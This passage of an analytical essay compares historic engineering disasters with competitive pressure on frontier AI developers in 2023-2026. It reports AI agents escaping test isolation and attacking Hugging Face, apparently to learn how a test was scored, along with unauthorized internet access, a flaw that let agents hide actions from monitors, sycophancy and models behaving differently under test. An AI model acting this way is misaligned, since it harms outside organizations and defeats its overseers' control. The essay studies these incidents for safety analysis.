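A single company's culture can't fully explain these decisions, because regulators supported all of them. The Air Registration Board approved the Comet's return, the CPSC's first recall offered customers a replacement Note 7, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying. Rivalry doesn't explain them well either, because a monopoly would also lose money on idle aircraft and face angry customers.

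The missing precautions were different, though. Waiting for a diagnosis would have prevented the second Comet crash. Boeing and the FAA already had a diagnosis, but they needed to test the emergency procedure with ordinary airline crews.

NASA's repair of the shuttle's booster joint shows that a slower correction can work. The Rogers Commission told NASA not to rule out any design too early because of schedule or cost. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned and tested the joint. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a disaster before Columbia's last flight.

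### Which remedy fits which cause

A company can improve its own safety culture without waiting for its rivals. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and created a separate safety department. But precautions cost money, and competitors that do without them may charge less or move faster. A rule that binds every company removes this advantage. The rear-impact standard that applied to American cars from the 1977 models required Ford's American competitors to protect their fuel tanks too. If the FAA had required simulator training for any new system like MCAS, Boeing could not have gained an advantage by avoiding that training.

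Leveson expected that government would have to step in as companies came under more pressure to release products quickly. She thought people would otherwise turn to the courts, and worried that fear of lawsuits would stifle innovation.

Rules that apply to every company don't solve every problem. Carmakers lobbied together to weaken and delay the fuel-tank standard, and the FAA found that the MAX complied with its regulations. The Comet exceeded the requirements of its day but needed a better test.

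An agreement between rivals would not have changed Thomson's travel plans or the launch date for Node 2. Each project needed someone who could delay a flight and didn't answer to the people who had promised the date. The Rogers Commission recommended giving a new NASA safety office direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

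## What studies of many firms and products show

Whether an industry needs rules against haste depends on how often competition makes its products less safe. Famous disasters can't show how often that happens, because writers choose them for having ended badly. Suppose 900 engineering projects have a close rival and 1% of them end in disaster, while another 100 have no rival and 2% of them do. Nine of the eleven disasters would involve a rival, even though competition halves the risk in this invented example.

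Studying only disasters repeats the mistake NASA's managers made before the Challenger launch, when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. To estimate the effect of competition, researchers also need to study projects that ended well and projects that faced little competition.

### A test worth running that a firm won't run

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm is about to launch a machine that has a 2% chance of containing a hidden fault, which another month of testing would certainly find. If the firm sells the machine with the fault, an accident will cause $1 billion of damage, and the firm will pay $200 million of that. The test costs $2 million, and waiting a month for the machine costs buyers $3 million. The firm loses $10 million in profit if a rival takes its customers during that month, but only $1 million if they have no other supplier. Profit that moves to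 the rival is not a loss to society.

| | Society | Firm with a rival | Firm without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage avoided | $20 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the delay | $3 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Net result of testing | Gain of $15 million | Loss of $8 million | Gain of $1 million |

Having a rival makes the firm skip a test it would otherwise run. It would still run the test if courts made it pay more than $600 million of the damage, or if the chance of a fault were above 6%. A rule that made the rival wait too could cut the cost of delay back to about $1 million. If the chance of a fault were below 0.5%, the test wouldn't be worth its cost to society either.

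The firm's managers act on their own estimate of the chance of a fault, which may be wrong. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, they would skip the test even if they had no rival and expected to pay the full $1 billion. Liability and an agreement with competitors not to race do little to correct overconfidence.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a similar trade-off mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI, but thought it could apply to any technology race where the winner gains a large advantage.

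Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in ability, so cutting safety is a very effective way to win.

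The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering safety only adds a risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

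Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
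| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, much as players did when they fell behind in the laboratory race. A leader that knows a rival is close will also cut safety to stay ahead.

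Adding teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that cutting safety always helps a team win and that the losers get no share of the market. In practice, an unsafe prototype can also delay a project, and competitors can share a market, as Airbus and Boeing did when both sold thousands of aircraft. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model and argued that developers might need some safety to make a product that works.

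The model's most important omission is safety learning. The teams choose once, and the only possible accident is the final disaster, so nobody gets a warning or repairs a fault after a smaller failure. The model therefore explains why a race could make each team less careful, but it can't show whether competitors would ignore an O-ring that came back burnt.

### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

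In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to charge drug companies fees and agreed to review their applications faster. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. That year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

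The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the results. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives Carpenter's corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently, since the 88 drugs were only 28% of Carpenter's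 total.

After the correction, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions piled up just before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an interest in defending the agency, but the objection is serious, because a drug that is hard to assess may take longer to review and also be more dangerous, with or without a deadline.

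The evidence that deadlines cause harm is much weaker than the original figures suggest, though a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that deadlines are harmless, especially when serious problems are rare. The evidence is also about schedule pressure rather than competition. Drug companies wanted faster decisions, but a drug approved near its deadline may not have had a competitor.

### Racing to publish and competing to be lenient

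Scientists often race to publish a discovery first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, has objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of thousands of projects.

They first predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Researchers finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

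The link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work changed little after allowing for the size and complexity of the molecules, which might have made important proteins harder to study. The link was also weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. This supports the idea that racing was at least partly responsible.

The direct comparison is less convincing, because structures that turned out to have a competing team took about five months less but were not detectably worse in quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to a noisy measure of competition, since the archive records only the races that happened, not the ones scientists feared. This is reasonable, but it means the finding about quality depends on their statistical prediction of where competition would be.

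They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, telling some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project and others that this was unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. These were stated intentions, and only about one in ten of the scientists contacted responded. Even so, the results suggest that people can hurry a great deal without dropping most of their checks.

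Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that those improvements have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming it costs $120,000 to redo a typical structure. Delayed correction is more dangerous for aircraft than for protein structures in an archive, because a faulty aircraft carries passengers until someone fixes or replaces it.

Competition can also undermine a safety check when customers want to pass it. New York drivers must take their cars to licensed private garages for emissions tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage.

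Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was larger for older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate. Among garages facing competition, new ones were more lenient than established ones.

Bennett and colleagues also checked whether garages in busy areas were learning tricks from each other instead of competing. They looked at garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These garages were not more lenient when other garages were nearby. The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates without observing it directly, but this comparison makes the inference fairly strong.

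### Where competition went with better safety

Other research suggests the opposite. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and were more likely to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. The researchers concluded that competition deters misconduct and that governments could promote competition for that reason. Bennett and his colleagues cite earlier studies that link competition to better health outcomes and more timely delivery, but describe the evidence on competition and quality as mixed.

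Aviation's overall safety record is the most important counterexample to set against the 737 MAX. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal control over American airlines' fares and routes, which let them compete much harder. The accident rate kept falling over the following decades. In the decade before the MAX was grounded, American airlines had almost no passenger deaths, even though they competed on price and Airbus and Boeing competed for their orders. Will Hunt's 2020 report on aviation and AI safety examines why this competition didn't make flying less safe overall.

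The falling accident rate shows that fierce competition can coexist with a very good safety record. It doesn't prove that competition helped, because better engines, navigation and training would have reduced accidents anyway. The 737 MAX is evidence that rivalry can contribute to a particular failure, not that it makes air travel more dangerous overall.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, and none compares how often major disasters happen with and without competition. But differences in their settings may help explain why their results conflict.

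The first is who suffers from poor quality. A driver benefits when their dirty car passes its emissions test, while other people breathe the fumes. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so garages had a reason to please them. Airline passengers, by contrast, don't want a lenient safety check on their own aircraft. If it crashes, the airline also stands to lose customers and an expensive aircraft, and to pay compensation.

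Customers must also be able to recognize good quality and willing to reward it. Structural biologists could look up accuracy scores, but their profession still rewarded speed. A team that came second was nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. New York fixed the price of emissions tests, so garages couldn't attract customers with a discount, and customers most wanted to pass.

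A strong regulator can help, but only if it can detect the problem. New York audited its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, visiting each at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet competition had still made tests more lenient. An improper pass leaves little evidence, whereas an airliner crash leads to a public investigation that competitors can learn from.

Before a crash, though, even an airline may not know which parts of an aircraft are unsafe. Buyers of the 737 MAX could compare its fuel consumption and training costs with those of the A320neo, but not how the two aircraft would respond to a faulty sensor, because most had never heard of MCAS. Competition gave Boeing a strong reason to improve the features its customers could see, but customers had to rely on certification for the rest.

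## Frontier AI companies under competition, 2023–2026

No American agency has to approve a new AI model before its maker releases it, so customers of frontier AI companies can't rely on certification the way the 737 MAX's buyers did. They depend mostly on the tests each company runs on its own models, and several writers think competition is cutting those tests short.

### Who draws the comparison

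*Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares the race to train general-purpose models with the pressure to launch Challenger. Its author, a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, fears that companies will build bigger models before evaluating the risks. The essay recommends learning from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for checking submarine hulls, begun in 1963. No submarine certified under it has been lost; the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was uncertified because of schedule pressure. The essay names no AI company that had dropped a test, so it is more a warning than evidence that competition has cut testing short.

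In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used the Pinto and the 737 MAX to argue that competition leads companies to sell unsafe products. The 737 MAX is the better example, at least on pilot training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, that cutting corners often helps a company compete. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and point out that both firms are still giants. Boeing survived, but its shortcut cost about $20 billion, which is hard to call profitable. Their claim that Boeing's management knew about the flaws in its software goes too far, since the MAX's chief engineer said he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor.

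Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes a more hopeful lesson from aviation. In June 2026 he proposed that AI models should pass technical inspections as aircraft do, citing the FAA as the example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Yudkowsky and Soares had already objected when he compared AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress. By their account, he puts the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and no regulator would certify an airliner with that level of risk.

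Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that a disaster like the burning of the airship Hindenburg could shatter confidence in AI. He blamed the pressure to win customers before companies understand their products' flaws (Sample, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, 2026). He called such a disaster "very plausible" (The Guardian, *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster*, 2026). His evidence was that users can easily get around chatbots' safeguards. The safeguards may be weak because companies rushed, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to build better ones.

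### Testing times in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. An unnamed employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

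The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. In a 2025 lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had brought the date forward to beat Google. The allegation isn't proof, and the timing is weak evidence of motive. It is also hard to say what longer testing would have prevented, since the catastrophes OpenAI was testing for haven't happened.

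In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into that work. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Automated tests can find only the faults someone thought to test for, though they may well check more in a week than people once did in a month.

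On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

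The argument resembles the one on the night before Challenger's launch, when Roger Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger from cold O-rings. OpenAI's testers likewise had only an impression to set against their colleagues' figures. But OpenAI doesn't blame a rival or a deadline in its account, and it reversed its decision within days. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI overruled a warning, but not that it did so because of competition.

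### Safety policies that mention rivals

Frontier AI companies publish policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

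In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares had already complained that Anthropic changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them.

The best defence of such changes comes from Karnofsky (2024), who argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them as they learn, because thorough research on the risks could take decades. He expected companies to revise these policies often. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, had a personal interest in the argument, but it is reasonable. It justifies changes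 that follow from a better understanding of the danger, but not a rule that depends on how close a competitor is.

These clauses are clearer written evidence of competition than anything in the older cases. Boeing's employees wrote that they wanted to avoid training costs, but Boeing never published a rule making its precautions depend on what Airbus did. However, a company that allows itself to lower its standards may never do so, and both AI companies faced that choice several times in 2026.

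### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

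Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so it did not establish whether anyone had been in a hurry. OpenAI may simply have overestimated how well the test was isolated.

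Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations since April during badly configured tests.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) described the pause as partial. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (a stage in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

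### A second failure in September

On 20 September an internal OpenAI model that was still in training used the internet to reach an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. It had been trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog, but failed. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the most detailed account, drawing on OpenAI's own report. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff were relying on didn't work. Nobody is reported to have been hurt.

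OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the company's second pause in three months and linked it to other incidents, in which agents had probed government websites.

After a serious failure, OpenAI paused, tightened its controls and resumed, but its containment failed again 23 days after it restarted its largest run. This looks like the failed corrections of the Comet, the Note 7 and the 737 MAX. However, OpenAI's second incident was far milder than the attack in July, and its monitoring worked quickly, while the second Comet and 737 MAX failures were as catastrophic as the first. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's two incidents had a common cause.

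OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a better check than Samsung made on its replacement batteries, because OpenAI looked for faults it didn't know about. The company considered the new protections sufficient but admitted that future models might find other gaps.

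On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This counts strongly against the comparison with Challenger, because OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests shortly before a planned launch, even though Anthropic had released a new model only days earlier.

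### "We need to pace the frontier"

The calls for a slowdown began among employees. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. According to the statement, each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

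In early September, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace by the end of that day. Altman accepted that the change would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

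The companies found it easier to agree in public than to act together, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) predicted. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. One obstacle is that competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* says OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

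On 30 November both companies made new proposals. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They also wanted every laboratory to prove that its safeguards worked before passing an agreed threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. The proposal built on an essay that Pachocki had published eight days earlier, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

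Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for a slowdown, though his company earns more when others train more models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies could afford. This is a fair concern about the law Amodei wants, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would also delay its own work.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced in the same November essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, making it behave as people intend.

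Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving model abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time.

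StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter article by Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. But it also provides the best evidence that the delay was real, which is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

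Anthropic's prospectus also shows how hard it was competing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company planned to have its models improve their successors, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Yet Amodei wanted Congress to slow this process down. The company told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that it might not have time to evaluate new models. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, so these warnings aren't forecasts, but nobody would have expected Boeing to tell investors that its next aircraft might arrive before anyone had time to test it.

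### What outsiders could check

Most of what is known about these pauses comes from the companies, which decided when the problem was serious enough to stop and later whether they had fixed it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, provided some of the few independent findings. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

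METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

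Both companies had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised them for letting evaluators in but said the evaluators weren't getting everything employees could see, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. Competition can limit safety learning in this way even when no one cancels a test.

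### How much did stopping cost?

| When | What the company held back | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic's release of its Mythos model | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
| August | Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorized internet access |
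| October | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Failures in internal tests |
| November–January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it often had to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. Both statements are plausible, but neither company published figures that would let outsiders check them.

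Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors were unworried by it, because a major stock index added the company that day and some funds had to buy. OpenAI had run so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing some training may have been a smaller sacrifice than at another time.

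The companies also kept selling their existing models. Anthropic released a new one ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November. When BOAC grounded the Comet, it lost revenue from aircraft already in service, whereas a company that delays a training run loses future sales. Delaying training is sensible if the next model is the dangerous one, but it is an easier sacrifice. Holding back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a grounding, since the companies could have been selling both models.

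### Who heard the warnings

In 2026, leaders of the AI companies were giving warnings themselves, whereas in several of the older disasters warnings failed to reach the people in charge. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay. A culture that silences engineers is therefore a poor explanation of why development continued. The companies themselves cited competition, which is a better explanation.

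Both companies had reasons to say they couldn't stop alone, since the claim makes their rivals and the government share responsibility for whatever happens. The claim isn't entirely true, because both companies stopped some of their work alone. Armstrong and his colleagues' race model would have predicted less caution from Anthropic, which delayed its next model even though it knew its rivals were close and its February policy would have let it go ahead.

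OpenAI's record is closer to the older cases. According to Exame, the company acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to containment failures, an admission that is fairly credible because it made the company look bad. Like NASA with its damaged O-rings, OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the failure that made it stop. But NASA kept flying for four years after it first found a damaged ring, while OpenAI paused within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

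Critics thought the companies' response was still far too small. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

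The pauses in training lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, while the leading American companies were usually a few months apart, so no pause was long enough to show what a company would do if being careful meant losing its place. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January 2027. Deciding whether to extend will be a harder test than the first six weeks, because each further month would use up more of its lead.

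## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Anthropic's delay will help only if its engineers can find and fix what is wrong with a model. De Havilland and Boeing eventually did that with their aircraft, after people had died. Their failures did not threaten the rest of the world, their aircraft did not behave differently because they were being tested, and regulators could ground the planes. AI companies lack some of these advantages but have others, such as being able to withdraw a bad model within hours.

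### Getting another try

The Comet crashes off Elba and Naples killed 56 people, and everyone else could learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI much more capable than people could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. If they are right, AI is far more dangerous than any of the older machines.

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* draws on space probes, which engineers can't retrieve for repair. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA knew the physics behind its Mars Observer probe well, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapour that had leaked and built up during eleven months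 in space, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

Yudkowsky argues that engineers can safely experiment only on AI too weak to kill everyone. When a stronger system exists, they have to rely on what they learned from the weaker ones, under conditions they have never tested. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He doesn't claim that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, or that a hostile AI would win instantly.

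Yudkowsky's critics mostly disagree with him about how much such experiments teach. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, expects to learn a lot from trial and error before the critical attempt. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith suggests keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over if it tried, though he thinks some other critical tries are harder to avoid. Yudkowsky replies that if the whole arrangement fails, nobody will get to design a better one.

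Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against Yudkowsky in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question.

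The word "immediately" fits the older cases poorly. NASA flew the shuttle for four years after first finding a damaged O-ring. The older cases also show why a speculative risk can deserve urgent attention. In March 1954 nobody knew whether the Comet's cabin was dangerous, but a test could have settled the question, which was a reason to run it before carrying passengers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise objects to classing risks as speculative and then giving them low priority.

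Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of their predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already failed or soon will. But the prediction about persuasion is hard to test. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate willingly, so success wouldn't show that AI could talk them into something dangerous.

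### Machines that may notice the test

Unlike the Comet's cabin in the water tank, an AI model might recognize when someone is testing it and behave better than it would in use. This ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness, and it would make a good test result weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use.

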